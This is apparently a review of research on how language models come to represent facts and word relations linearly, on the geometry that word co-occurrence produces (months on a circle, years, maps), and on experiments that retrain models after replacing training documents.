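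Company CEOs are a clearer case, because a company's name rarely reveals who runs it. GPT-J correctly named the CEOs of 69 companies, but none of the linear methods that Hernandez and colleagues tried reached a faithfulness above 6%. The model must retrieve these names in a way the linear maps don't capture.

A relation's linear map can also recover the true answer when the model itself gives a false one. Hernandez and colleagues gave GPT-J prompts that repeated a falsehood, such as that the capital of England is Oslo, and then asked it to complete the sentence again. The model gave the true answer only 2% of the time. Applied to the model's vector for the subject, the relation's map ranked the true answer first 54% of the time. The vector still contained the information, although the prompt had led the model to answer something else.

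A poor score doesn't rule out linear structure, since the Jacobian method may miss it. In *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026) instead trained a linear classifier to reproduce the probabilities a model gives to a set of answers. For sentence properties such as tense and truthfulness, they found linear structure that the Jacobian method had missed. The results varied with the model, layer and wording of the question, so a threshold measured with one method and one set of prompts might not hold for others.

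The scoring creates errors in both directions. Both main scores use only the first token of the answer. When OLMo 3 was asked which university each of 91 people attended, 54 of its answers began with "University", a token that a map can match without identifying the institution. Faithfulness for presidents' birth and election years was at first 100%, but Rohweder and colleagues then noticed that the first token was just a space. Moving the space into the prompt lowered faithfulness to 74% and 79%.

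Whether a model represents a fact linearly seems to affect what it can learn from that fact later. Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, built new relations by replacing the answers of old ones with arbitrary labels, such as "crab" for every place in Europe and "zebra" for every place in Asia. They fine-tuned a model on some of the places, without mentioning continents, then tested whether it gave the right label to the others. A model trained to answer "crab" for Paris should also answer "crab" for Munich.

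The researchers tested 11 models on 70 relations. In each model, the better a linear classifier could read a relation's original answers from the subject vectors before fine-tuning, the better the new labels carried over, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.92. The correlations were still between 0.70 and 0.82 after the researchers controlled for how well the model recalled the original facts, how often the subjects appeared in pretraining text, and the numbers of subjects and answers. This evidence is also correlational, but it suggests that two facts a model recalls equally well can differ in how much they help it learn something new.

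### Estimating a corpus from a model

If frequent terms tend to have better maps, the quality of the maps might be used to estimate how often terms appear in a private training corpus. Merullo and colleagues trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to estimate term counts from measurements of a language model. One version used only the probability and accuracy of the model's answers, while the other also used faithfulness, causality and two related scores. The researchers tested both versions on relations that the random forest had not been trained on.

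They then trained the forest on one model and applied it to another, adjusting for the difference in the amount of training text. The table shows how often the estimate was within a factor of ten of the true count. The last column gives the result of always guessing the average count from the first model's data.

| What the forest estimates | With map scores | Without map scores | Average count |
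|---|---|---|---|
| Objects in GPT-J's corpus | 65% | 42% | 31% |
| Objects in OLMo's corpus | 49% | 41% | 41% |
| Pairs in GPT-J's corpus | 76% | 66% | 57% |
| Pairs in OLMo's corpus | 68% | 60% | 67% |

The map scores helped most in predicting object counts in GPT-J's corpus. In the other direction, from GPT-J to OLMo, the improvement was small compared with the variation in the results. For pairs, guessing the average already works fairly well because most of the counts are close together, and Merullo and colleagues consider the gain from the maps marginal.

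Individual estimates vary widely in accuracy. Using the fact that Menangle Park is in Australia, the forest estimated that "Australia" appears about 3.0 million times in GPT-J's corpus, compared with a true count of 3.6 million. Using the fact that the star Arcturus is in Boötes, it estimated 975,000 mentions of "Boötes", 346 times the true count of 2,817. It estimated 5,826 mentions of "Princess Diana" when the subject was Prince William and 131 when the subject was Prince Harry, but the true count is 27,094.

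The forest did better on relations similar to those it was trained on, such as those involving countries. It also needs the model's internal vectors, so it can only be used on models with public weights. At best, it gives a rough idea of whether a term is common or rare in a secret corpus.

### Why training favours linear structure

Frequency could affect which relations become linear without explaining why linear structure forms at all. Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, trace it to the way models learn to predict the next token. A model represents each context *x* by a vector *f*(*x*) and each possible next token by a vector *g*. The log-odds between two tokens depend only on the difference between their vectors:

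ln [*p*(king) / *p*(queen)] = *f*(*x*) · (*g*(king) − *g*(queen))

The dot means multiplying the vectors number by number and adding up the results. Suppose that in every context that leaves the person's sex open, "king" is twice as likely as "queen" and "man" twice as likely as "woman". The right-hand side must then equal ln 2, or about 0.69, for both pairs in all of these contexts. This is only possible if "king" minus "queen" and "man" minus "woman" are the same vector, apart from any directions that these contexts don't use. The model therefore has a single direction for male as opposed to female.

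Real text rarely has such constant odds, so Jiang and colleagues also looked at contexts that rule out one of the words. After "Her Majesty the", the probability of "king" should be close to zero, and the model can always lower its loss a little by increasing the difference in log-odds. They prove that in a simplified version of this problem, gradient descent gradually makes the difference vectors for all such pairs point in the same direction.

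In simulations with three to seven concepts and randomly chosen probabilities, the difference vectors for each concept had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.97, where 1 means exactly parallel. Training with Adam gave a similar pattern. In the language model LLaMA-2, the alignment was much weaker but still greater for matching concepts than for unrelated ones.

This theory gives a reason to expect linear structure, but it doesn't predict how many exposures a relation needs to develop that structure, or explain why a linear map works well for capitals but not for chief executives. It also deals with concepts that have two values, such as male and female, and a direction for these is much simpler than a matrix that maps every country to its capital.

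*All or None* (2024) shows that, under certain conditions, a relation is linear either in all models that assign the same next-token probabilities or in none of them. Under those conditions, the probabilities a model learns from its data determine whether the relation is linear.

### A direction for true statements

Another kind of linear structure may depend on which statements appear near each other in the training data. A linear classifier on a model's vectors can often separate true statements from false ones, even when the statements cover different subjects. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, propose that models learn this separation because true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near false ones. For example, a page that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to add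 that the Earth is flat, so a model can predict the second claim better if it represents the first as false.

They tested this with a very small model and sequences of four tokens, equivalent to "France Paris Japan Tokyo". In a proportion ρ of the sequences, both answers were correct, and in the rest, both were random. A model that tracks whether the first answer is correct can lower its loss on the second. With many possible answers, the saving approaches

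−ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

bits. This is 1 bit if half the sequences are true but only 0.08 bits if 99% are.

In the simplest version of the mechanism, the model learns to add one vector for the subject and another for the answer. These largely cancel out if the answer is correct, so a true pair leaves a shorter vector than a false one. The model then rescales every vector to the same length, a standard step called normalisation. This turns the difference in length into a difference in direction that a linear classifier can detect, and it also makes the model more confident about the next answer after a true pair.

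When 99% of the training sequences were true, a version of the model with more trainable parts learned the individual facts within about 1,000 batches, but the truth direction appeared only after about 7,500 batches, and did so abruptly. How often France and Paris appear together would not predict the appearance of this direction, although the model has to learn such facts before it can detect a mismatch.

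The evidence that natural text has the necessary pattern is weaker. In a collection of 2,913 news articles, Ravfogel and colleagues found that two events from the same article were both labelled false about twice as often as expected by chance. But labels of this kind normally mark events reported as not having happened, so an article that correctly reports two cancelled meetings would count as evidence of clustered falsehoods.

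Larger models do respond to nearby falsehoods as the hypothesis predicts. When a factual statement followed two false sentences, Llama 3 8B gave the correct answer less than a quarter as much probability as when the statement followed two true ones. Moving the model's vectors along the truth direction tended to raise the probability again.

In a Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights, recall and the truth direction developed together more gradually than in the small model. By step 3,000, the model completed 24% of the test facts correctly, and a classifier was only slightly better than chance at detecting whether the preceding statements were true. By the end of training, recall had reached 88% and the classifier had improved considerably. Ravfogel and colleagues found no evidence that normalisation created the direction in this model, where it emerged over many layers. They think normalisation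 is probably only one of several mechanisms that can produce it.

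## Months, years and maps: deriving geometry from word co-occurrence

In language models, the vectors for some groups of words form recognisable shapes. The vectors for the months lie roughly on a circle in calendar order, and those for historical years lie along a curved line. Researchers can recover a place's latitude and longitude from its vector with a simple formula. A model may be able to use these shapes. For example, it could find the month five months after November by moving five-twelfths of the way around the circle.

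Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, use how often words appear near each other in text to calculate what shapes the words' vectors should form. They then check the models for those shapes.

### Pointwise mutual information

A raw co-occurrence count depends partly on how common each word is. Suppose a corpus consists of a million short stretches of text, and "December" appears in 10,000 of them and "snow" in 2,000. If the two words were unrelated, about 20 stretches would contain both, since "December" appears in 1% of all stretches. If 60 contain both, the words appear together three times as often as expected by chance. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is the logarithm of this ratio:

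PMI(*i*, *j*) = ln [*P*(*i*, *j*) / (*P*(*i*) × *P*(*j*))]

Here *P*(*i*, *j*) is the probability that a stretch contains both words, and *P*(*i*) and *P*(*j*) are the probabilities that it contains each one. For "December" and "snow", the PMI is ln 3, about 1.10. If "August" is as common as "December" but shares only five stretches with "snow", its PMI with "snow" is ln 0.25, about −1.39. The word "the" might share 8,000 stretches with "December", far more than "snow" does. But if "the" appears in 80% of all stretches, chance alone predicts 8,000, so the PMI is zero.

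The PMI values for all pairs of words in a vocabulary form a matrix with one row and one column for each word. But the PMI of two words that never appear together is minus infinity, so Karkada and colleagues use a close substitute, the difference between the actual and expected co-occurrence divided by the average of the two. It always lies between −2 and 2, and for the pairs above it is 1 and −1.2. They calculated it for the 25,000 most common words in English Wikipedia, using 2.7 billion words of text. They counted two words as co-occurring if they were at most 16 words apart, and gave closer pairs more weight.

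### From the matrix to word vectors

A word embedding is a table that gives each word one vector, whatever sentence the word is in. The best-known method for making one, word2vec (2013), goes through a corpus and adjusts the vectors so that words that appear together end up with similar ones. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) credits Levy and Goldberg with showing in 2014 that this amounts to approximating the PMI matrix. Multiplying two words' vectors number by number and adding up the results gives roughly their PMI. *A Latent Variable Model Approach to PMI-based Word Embeddings* (2015) reports that vectors of about 300 numbers can approximate the matrix closely, even though the vocabulary is far larger.

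The best approximation of a given size comes from the matrix's eigenvectors. An eigenvector is a list of numbers, one for each word, that keeps its proportions when multiplied by the matrix. Every number in it grows or shrinks by the same factor, called the eigenvalue. Each eigenvector provides one coordinate for every word:

coordinate of word *i* = √λ × *v*(*i*)

where *v*(*i*) is the word's entry in the eigenvector, scaled to length 1, and λ is the eigenvalue. The eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues account for most of the matrix, so an embedding with 300 dimensions keeps the top 300. In earlier work, Karkada and other collaborators had shown that training word2vec leads to approximately the same vectors. Researchers can therefore calculate the vectors from the counts without running the training.

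### A circle from four seasons

To derive the circle, Karkada and colleagues assume that how strongly two months are associated depends only on the time between them. January and March should be as strongly associated as June and August, and December and January as strongly as January and February. This is nearly true in Wikipedia, where the association falls roughly exponentially as the gap grows.

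A matrix with this property is called circulant, because each row is the row above shifted one place to the right, with the last entry wrapping around to the front. Suppose, for example, that each of the four seasons has an association of 1 with itself, 0.4 with its neighbours and 0.1 with the opposite season.

| | Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
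| Spring | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Summer | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Autumn | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1 |

This matrix has four eigenvectors, shown here before scaling.

| Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.9 |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.9 |
| 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0.3 |

As a check on the second list, multiplying it by the row for winter gives 1 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.9. The row for spring gives 0.4 × 1 + 0.4 × (−1) = 0, and the other two rows give −0.9 and 0. The four results are the original list multiplied by 0.9.

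The first eigenvector gives every season the same coordinate, so it doesn't separate them. The next two have equal eigenvalues. After scaling, they put winter at (0.67, 0), spring at (0, 0.67), summer at (−0.67, 0) and autumn at (0, −0.67). These points lie on a circle in calendar order, each a quarter-turn from the next.

The two lists are a cosine and a sine wave sampled at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. With 12 months, the samples are 30 degrees apart. Sines and cosines are eigenvectors of every circulant matrix. The sine and cosine at each frequency have equal eigenvalues because no month is special as a starting point, so the shape is a circle rather than an ellipse.

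The circle dominates because nearby seasons are more strongly associated than distant ones. If the association were 0.1 for neighbours and 0.4 for opposites, the alternating eigenvector would have an eigenvalue of 1.2 and the circular pair only 0.6. The clearest pattern would then group winter with summer and spring with autumn.

### Ripples, years and dates

The fourth eigenvector in the example adds a smaller third coordinate, which is 0.27 for winter and summer and −0.27 for spring and autumn. In three dimensions, the circle bends up at two opposite sides and down at the other two, like a saddle. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar rise and fall for the months, along the direction of third-greatest variation, in small networks trained to compress and reconstruct text statistics.

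With more points around the year, there are more of these ripples, which complete two, three or more cycles a year. If the association falls exponentially with time, the size of the wave with *n* cycles approaches

*aₙ* = √[2σ / (1 + σ²π²*n*²)]

as the points get closer together. The constant σ measures how slowly the association falls, in units of half a year. If it falls to about a third over three months, σ is about 0.5, and the wave with two cycles is 56% as large as the main circle. The wave with three cycles is 39% as large. A flat plot of the two strongest components shows a plain circle, and the ripples appear only when more components are added. Karkada and colleagues also treated each date, such as "January 1", as a single word, and the vectors for the 365 dates traced the predicted curves.

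Years don't wrap around, since 2020 is not next to 1700. The eigenvectors are still waves, but they no longer have to complete a whole number of cycles, and the two strongest components form an open curve instead of a closed circle. Plotting any two components against each other should give a Lissajous figure, the curve traced by a point that oscillates along two axes at once. The Wikipedia vectors for the years 1700 to 2020 follow these figures closely, apart from small kinks at the two world wars. So much of Wikipedia's text about the war years concerns the wars that the association between two years no longer depends only on the gap between them.

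The same derivation could apply to a number line. But the compressed lines that Awad and colleagues measured would probably need a different rule, such as one where the association between two numbers depends on their ratio.

The waves also explain why a linear probe can read off dates. A linear probe multiplies each number in a vector by a fixed weight and adds up the results, and it seems odd that such a simple formula could turn a set of waves into a year. But a sum of waves can approximate a straight line. If a period runs from −1 to 1, then between those ends

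*x* = (2/π) × (sin π*x* − ½ sin 2π*x* + ⅓ sin 3π*x* − …)

For the date *x* = 0.5, the first wave gives 0.64, the first three together give 0.42, and the first five together give 0.55. The waves are the coordinates of the word vectors, so a probe only has to find the right weights.

Karkada and colleagues prove that, for evenly spaced points, the best probe's squared error falls at least as fast as 1/*r*, where *r* is the number of components it uses. For a two-dimensional map, the guaranteed rate is slower, at 1/√*r*. They trained each probe on 60 years chosen at random from 1900 to 2020 and tested it on the rest. The training error fell about as predicted. Once a probe had 60 components, it could fit its training years exactly and did badly on the others, but a standard penalty on large weights prevented this overfitting.

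For maps, the researchers used the 48 contiguous US states. Because the states are unevenly spaced, the eigenvectors have no simple formula, so the researchers calculated them numerically from a matrix in which association falls exponentially with distance. The strongest components vary gradually across the country. Vectors from Wikipedia and from two Google models showed similar patterns. The researchers chose the rate of decay by eye but report that the rate made little difference to the patterns.

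### Deleting the months' co-occurrences

The derivation so far uses only the months' co-occurrences with each other, but the months form a circle even when these are deleted. Karkada and colleagues set every entry for a pair of months in the Wikipedia matrix to zero, the value for unrelated words, and calculated vectors with 1,000 dimensions. The months were still in the right order around the circle, and multiplying their vectors together even gave values close to the deleted entries.

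The circle remains because many other words are also associated with seasons. "Ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" shows the opposite pattern. When the researchers reduced the matrix to the 12 months and ten strongly seasonal words, again without the entries for pairs of months, the circle reappeared. When they replaced the seasonal words with the number words from "one" to "seventeen", the months came out in the wrong order. Adding more words made the circle more accurate, and seasonal words helped more than random ones.

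The definition of an eigenvector shows how this works. For December, it says that

λ × *v*(December) = sum over all words *j* of *M*(December, *j*) × *v*(*j*)

where *M* is the matrix. December's coordinate is therefore a weighted sum of the coordinates of every word in the vocabulary, and the months contribute only 12 of the terms. Suppose 1,000 seasonal words, including the months, are spread evenly around the year, and the association between two of them is *c* times the cosine of the angle between their seasons. The eigenvalue for the circle is then 500*c*, and deleting the entries for pairs of months can change it by at most 6*c*.

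This protection depends on the vectors having far fewer dimensions than there are words. In the idealised theory, vectors with enough dimensions to reproduce the whole matrix would also reproduce the deleted entries as zeros, and the circle would disappear. The researchers edited the matrix, not the text, so a sentence about skiing in December and January still contributed to the counts for "ski" with each month. They didn't train a language model on a corpus without such sentences.

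Even so, the result shows that how often two words appear together need not determine how their vectors are arranged. January and July could never appear in the same sentence and still end up on opposite sides of the circle, because of the other words near each of them. This makes the thresholds that Merullo and colleagues found for linear maps harder to interpret, because a pair's co-occurrence count may partly be a proxy for the other words that appear near both.

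However, the result is unlikely to carry over to arbitrary facts, because while many words indicate the season, hardly any indicate a particular person's birthday. When Kandpal and colleagues deleted the documents that linked the subjects of trivia questions to their answers, accuracy fell.

### Analogies and hierarchies

Karkada and colleagues' argument about deleted pairs builds on earlier work about analogies. In many word embeddings, taking the vector for "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" gives a vector close to "queen". In *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025) explain this by supposing that each word has a set of two-valued attributes, such as royal or not royal and male or female. Each attribute independently affects how often two words appear together, so that agreeing on an attribute might multiply their co-occurrence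 by 1.5 and differing on it by 0.5.

PMI is a logarithm, so it turns these products into sums, with one term for each attribute. The matrix then needs only one axis per attribute, plus one for a constant, and each word's position along an axis depends only on its value for that attribute. With +1 for royal and for male, and −1 for their opposites, the analogy becomes

king (+1, +1) − man (−1, +1) + woman (−1, −1) = (+1, −1)

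which is the position of "queen". Without the logarithm, the matrix also has axes for combinations of attributes, and analogies can become less accurate as more axes are included. Vectors based on the logarithm did better on Wikipedia too, in a test with 19,544 analogies of 13 kinds.

For each kind of analogy, Korchinski and colleagues then deleted the co-occurrences of all the matching pairs, such as "king" with "queen" and "man" with "woman". This hardly reduced accuracy because, as with the months, each attribute affects a word's co-occurrence with the whole vocabulary, and the deleted pairs are a tiny part of that. The analogies in their artificial data also still held when they kept only 15% of the words, which removes more than 97% of the matrix, and added random noise. Their main simplification is to assume that every word has one fixed set of attributes, which is not true of ambiguous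 words such as "bank".

Nested categories need a different rule. In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) use WordNet, a database that records, for example, that an owl is a bird and a bird is an animal. They found that the association between two words falls roughly exponentially with the number of steps between them in this hierarchy. To illustrate, among the words "flower", "tree", "bird" and "fish", the association might be 1 for each word with itself, 0.5 between the two plants or the two animals, and 0.1 between a plant and an animal.

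| Flower | Tree | Bird | Fish | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.7 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1.3 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0.5 |

After the constant pattern, the strongest pattern separates plants from animals, and the weaker ones separate flowers from trees and birds from fish. Nava and Wyart prove that broad divisions come before finer ones in any evenly branching binary tree, provided the association between words is positive and falls with their distance in the tree.

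They tested this on groups of 15 words sampled from many parts of WordNet, using word2vec-style vectors and the vectors that a Gemma model with 2 billion weights uses to score possible next tokens. Both matched the predicted patterns much better than the same vectors with their labels shuffled, though this is a fairly weak test. The co-occurrence model also reproduced a more specific pattern. Other researchers had found that the difference between the vectors for a category and its parent, such as "bird" and "animal", is nearly at right angles to the parent's vector. They explained this arrangement by its usefulness, because it would let a model switch from birds to fish without affecting whether it is talking about an animal. Nava and Wyart get nearly the same angles from co-occurrence alone, so the angles are not good evidence that a model developed the arrangement for that purpose.

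### From fixed vectors to language models

All these proofs apply to word embeddings. A language model also gives each token a fixed vector at first, but then changes it at every layer according to the surrounding text. Karkada and colleagues compared their predictions with Gemma 2 2B, a Google language model, mainly by plotting the two side by side. The circle of months and the curve of years in the model look much as predicted.

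Other features of the model's vectors reflect tokenization rather than the calendar or the map. Gemma splits numbers into single digits, so 1735, 1835 and 1935 have similar vectors. For the states, the strongest component separated two-token names, such as New York, from the rest, and the researchers left it out of their comparison. Even for word embeddings, the predictions are approximate. The simplest version of the theory requires that no eigenvalue is negative, but about half of the eigenvalues for Wikipedia are negative. The theory still predicts the relative sizes of the waves correctly, but usually not their absolute sizes.

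Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, argue that co-occurrence can't fully explain a model's geometry because the model reshapes that geometry from layer to layer. For each attention head, a component that moves information between tokens, they measured how much each common token attends, on average, to each of the others. They used these averages and the model's weights to predict how each token's average vector changes through the layers. They then repeated the predictions with counts of co-occurrence within five words in place of the attention averages, and again with no context. The table shows the average cosine similarity between the predicted and actual vectors.

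| Basis of the prediction | GPT-2 | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Average attention | 0.907 | 0.830 |
| Co-occurrence | 0.834 | 0.724 |
| Token without context | 0.797 | 0.686 |

Co-occurrence scored much lower on a third model, Qwen3 14B, but the calculation was numerically unstable. Average attention predicts the geometry better than co-occurrence because it comes from the trained model, while co-occurrence comes only from text, but it doesn't explain where the attention patterns came from. Adler and colleagues found that average attention is strongly correlated with co-occurrence, which may be why co-occurrence alone works as well as it does.

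They also looked at when context starts to matter. In three Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion weights, they replaced the attention output for the 1,000 most common tokens with an estimate based only on which tokens are present, not their order. Up to about step 100, this made almost no difference to the loss, which had already fallen by more than 3. After about step 128, the replacement raised the loss noticeably in all three models. A theory based on simple word statistics is therefore most accurate for a model early in training. Finished models keep much of the geometry but add a good deal of computation that such a theory leaves out.

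### Structure that co-occurrence may not explain

What co-occurrence could teach a model is less obvious in long texts. Passages of several hundred words hardly ever appear twice, so each has only one next word in the training data, and a model can't learn that two passages are similar by comparing the range of words that follow them. In *Structure Before Collapse*, Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026) reproduced this situation with three artificial languages. In the simplest one, an input such as "768 dark-red small-circle" always has the answer "red-circle". The number makes every input unique, and the answer "red-circle" is no more closely related to the answer "red-square" than to "blue-star".

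Early in training, small language models nevertheless gave similar vectors to inputs with the same colour or shape. After thousands of passes over the same 800 examples, this similarity faded, and the distances between the groups of inputs for the eight answers became more equal. The largest models showed both phases most clearly.

The experiment shows that a meaningful arrangement can appear even when whole passages don't share next words. Co-occurrence between individual words could still explain it, because "dark-red" appears before the answers for red circles, red squares and other red shapes. Zhao and colleagues found the same two phases in a much simpler model that adds up the vectors of the input words and ignores their order, which suggests that these word-level associations may be enough. The fading may matter little in practice, since language models usually process most of their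 training text only once or a few times.

Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, offer stronger evidence that learning can go beyond co-occurrence. They trained models on transcripts that include both conversations with young children and descriptions of the scene. Each word had two unrelated tokens, one for the description and one for speech, so a model had to learn that the "book" in the scene and the spoken "book" go together. For 100 nouns, they measured how much more likely a model was to predict the spoken word when the scene contained the matching object rather than a different one.

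At each checkpoint, they also measured how much of the variation between nouns could be explained by how often the two tokens appeared in the same 512-token chunk of training text. In transformers, the standard design for language models, this proportion rose sharply early in training and then fell, while the models kept getting better at using the scene. Mamba-2, a newer design, showed the same pattern. LSTMs, an older design, increasingly reflected co-occurrence but hardly learned to use the scene.

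The correlation could fall even if co-occurrence still mattered, because models that had learned the link well for both common and rare nouns would leave less variation for the counts to explain. But Wu and colleagues also found a mechanism that uses the current scene. Some attention heads in the middle layers carry information from the object in the description to the position where the model predicts the spoken word. Switching these heads off in a 12-layer transformer raised the average loss on the spoken word from 4.77 to 5.62, while switching off the same number of random heads left it almost unchanged.

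Context also changes the circle of months. In the Wikipedia embedding, the month of May and the verb "may" share a vector, which lies away from the circle. Karkada and colleagues therefore left it out when they calculated the circle's axes. Gemma has the same problem when the prompt contains only the name of the month. When the prompt is "The month of the year is May", the distortion fades through the layers and the months form a better circle. A matrix with one row for both meanings can't explain this, and Karkada and colleagues leave a theory of it to future work.

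## Replacing documents during training to test cause and effect

Kandpal and colleagues tested whether co-occurrences cause correct answers by deleting documents and repeating a whole training run. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) instead returned to an early checkpoint, replaced some of the documents that came next, and repeated only a short stretch of training.

### How the method works

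Nadkarni and colleagues first looked for facts that the OLMo 2 models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters had just learned. They took facts from ParaRel, a set of statements such as "The capital city of Greece is Athens", and had each model rank a list of possible answers. A fact counted as newly learned at a checkpoint if the model had got it wrong at every earlier checkpoint and got it right from that checkpoint until step 10,000 for the smaller model or step 30,000 for the larger.

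Next, they searched the training data between the previous checkpoint and that one for documents that mention both the subject and the object, such as Greece and Athens. They replaced each of these with an unrelated document from the next stretch of training data, nearly always one with the same number of tokens.

They then went back to the earlier checkpoint and trained on the altered text, keeping the other documents, their order and the learning rate the same. They compared the result with a model retrained from the same checkpoint on the original text. They ran each version five times because even runs on identical text gave slightly different results.

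To test whether extra documents speed up learning, the researchers moved the documents about facts the model would learn in the next stretch of training into the current one.

### Removing and adding facts

The table shows how much of the text the researchers replaced in each test.

| Weights | Training steps | Newly learned facts | Documents with both names | Documents with either name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
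| 1 billion | 1,500 to 2,000 | 121 | 2.9% | 24.0% |
| 1 billion | 2,500 to 3,000 | 367 | 4.7% | 35.0% |
| 7 billion | 2,000 to 2,150 | 272 | 2.2% | 43.7% |
| 7 billion | 3,000 to 3,150 | 62 | 0.5% | 17.3% |

Replacing the documents that mentioned both names lowered accuracy on these facts in all four tests. But accuracy stayed 30.7 to 66.5 percentage points above the majority baseline, the score from always giving the most common answer for a relation. Replacing every document that mentioned either name stopped the learning completely.

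So recent co-occurrences help a model learn a fact, but other text contributes too. This may be partly because of how the researchers chose the facts. They counted a fact as "newly learned" when the right answer overtook the wrong ones, and earlier text may already have brought it close to doing so.

In a further test, the replacement documents stated the same kind of relation about other subjects. This lowered accuracy about as much as unrelated documents did, so a document about the capital of Italy, for example, apparently can't replace one about the capital of Greece.

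The results of removing every document with either name are harder to interpret. Many of the objects are countries or languages, such as Russia or English, so this replaced up to 53% of the tokens. The model may have failed because it lacked information about the subjects, or because it was trained less on producing the objects' names. Accuracy on the other facts hardly changed, which suggests that the altered text did no general damage, though the model already knew most of those facts well or didn't know them at all, so accuracy on them was less likely to change anyway.

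In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) used a better control for the amount of text removed. They further trained an English model with 572 million weights on about 60 billion tokens of Persian and tested it in Persian on 500 facts. Each question had four wrong options similar to the right answer.

| Persian text removed | Share removed | Accuracy |
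|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 46.6% |
| Sentences with both subject and object | 0.6% | 40.0% |
| All sentences with the subject | 8.5% | 32.4% |
| Random sentences with neither | 7.8% | 47.2% |

Removing random sentences made no real difference, so the drop must have come from losing information about the subjects rather than from losing text in general. The original English model, which had no training in Persian, scored 26.0%.

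Adding documents had the opposite effect. When Nadkarni and colleagues moved documents containing the co-occurrences into an earlier stretch of training, accuracy on the facts rose in every test and ended well above the majority baseline. Accuracy never reached 100%, although the original model had learned all of these facts by the end of the next stretch. The original model must therefore have learned partly from documents in that stretch that the researchers didn't move.

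### Finding documents with search methods

Many test questions don't link two names. For example, one from SciQ, a set of science exam questions, asks what photosynthetic protists use to create food (light energy). Nadkarni and colleagues searched for documents related to such questions in two ways. BM25 is a keyword search that scores a document by the words it shares with the question and correct answer, and by how common those words are. Dense Passage Retriever (DPR) uses neural networks to turn questions and documents into vectors, then finds documents with vectors similar to the question's.

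For each newly learned question, the researchers replaced the 1,000 highest-scoring documents with low-scoring ones. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. MMLU covers 57 academic subjects, and OpenBookQA is another set of science questions.

| Test | Weights | Original text | Keyword matches replaced | DPR matches replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 1 billion | 89.8 | 48.3 | 59.4 |
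| SciQ | 7 billion | 80.6 | 50.6 | 55.0 |
| OpenBookQA | 1 billion | 88.7 | 70.2 | 78.0 |
| OpenBookQA | 7 billion | 78.0 | 65.3 | 70.0 |
| MMLU | 1 billion | 89.8 | 76.0 | 86.0 |
| MMLU | 7 billion | 84.8 | 46.8 | 57.1 |

The majority baseline is 25.0% for SciQ and slightly higher for the other two, so the models still learned a good deal from the documents that remained. The OpenBookQA results use only about 50 questions per model, so each question accounts for about two percentage points of accuracy.

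Replacing the keyword matches lowered accuracy more than replacing the DPR matches in all six comparisons. One likely reason is that more of the keyword matches contained the answer. Nadkarni and colleagues had GPT-5 read the top 20 documents for each question, and it judged the keyword matches relevant more often than the DPR matches on every test. An unusual word like "herpetologists" is a strong clue that a document will help with a question about what herpetologists study. DPR may return documents on a similar subject that don't contain the answer.

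The other reason is that the keyword matches were longer, so replacing them changed more of the text. For SciQ and the smaller model, keyword search replaced 18.9% of the tokens and DPR replaced 10.3%. Relative to the share of tokens replaced, DPR had the larger effect in four of the six comparisons. The amount of text may not matter much, since the researchers found in exploratory tests that replacing 2,000 documents per question instead of 1,000 made little difference. Still, I wouldn't conclude that keyword search finds better documents in general without a test that replaces equal amounts of text.

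### Pronouns and occupations

Replacing a whole document removes everything in it. To study gender bias, researchers have made a much smaller change, swapping only the pronouns.

Biderman and colleagues changed masculine pronouns to feminine ones in the training data near the end of training for four Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They then tested the models on WinoBias, whose sentences each mention two occupations and a pronoun. The models had to choose "him" or "her" as a replacement for an occupation such as "the librarian".

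All four models chose the stereotyped pronoun less often than before, and the largest went from favouring stereotypes to favouring their opposites. Bias also fell on CrowS-Pairs, which compares the probabilities a model assigns to more and less stereotyped sentences. However, those scores fluctuated during training, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the bias itself was changing or the test was unreliable. The models' general ability to predict text barely declined.

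Because the swap covered every masculine pronoun, the models may partly have learned to prefer "her" regardless of occupation. Nadkarni and colleagues made a narrower change to OLMo 2's training data. They swapped pronouns only in documents that mention an occupation for which the model had shown bias, and the direction of the swap depended on the stereotype. They also used WinoBias differently, asking which occupation the pronoun refers to in sentences such as "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design." The sentence already contains the pronoun, so a general preference for "she" wouldn't by itself change the answer.

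The swap affected less than 1% of the tokens. It narrowed the gap in accuracy between stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences in both models, for both male and female stereotypes, and narrowed it more in the smaller model. The tests used only 18 to 91 pairs of sentences, but the results agree with those from Pythia. The researchers didn't check whether a pronoun referred to the occupation, so it seems that a pronoun can have some effect just by appearing in the same document as the occupation.

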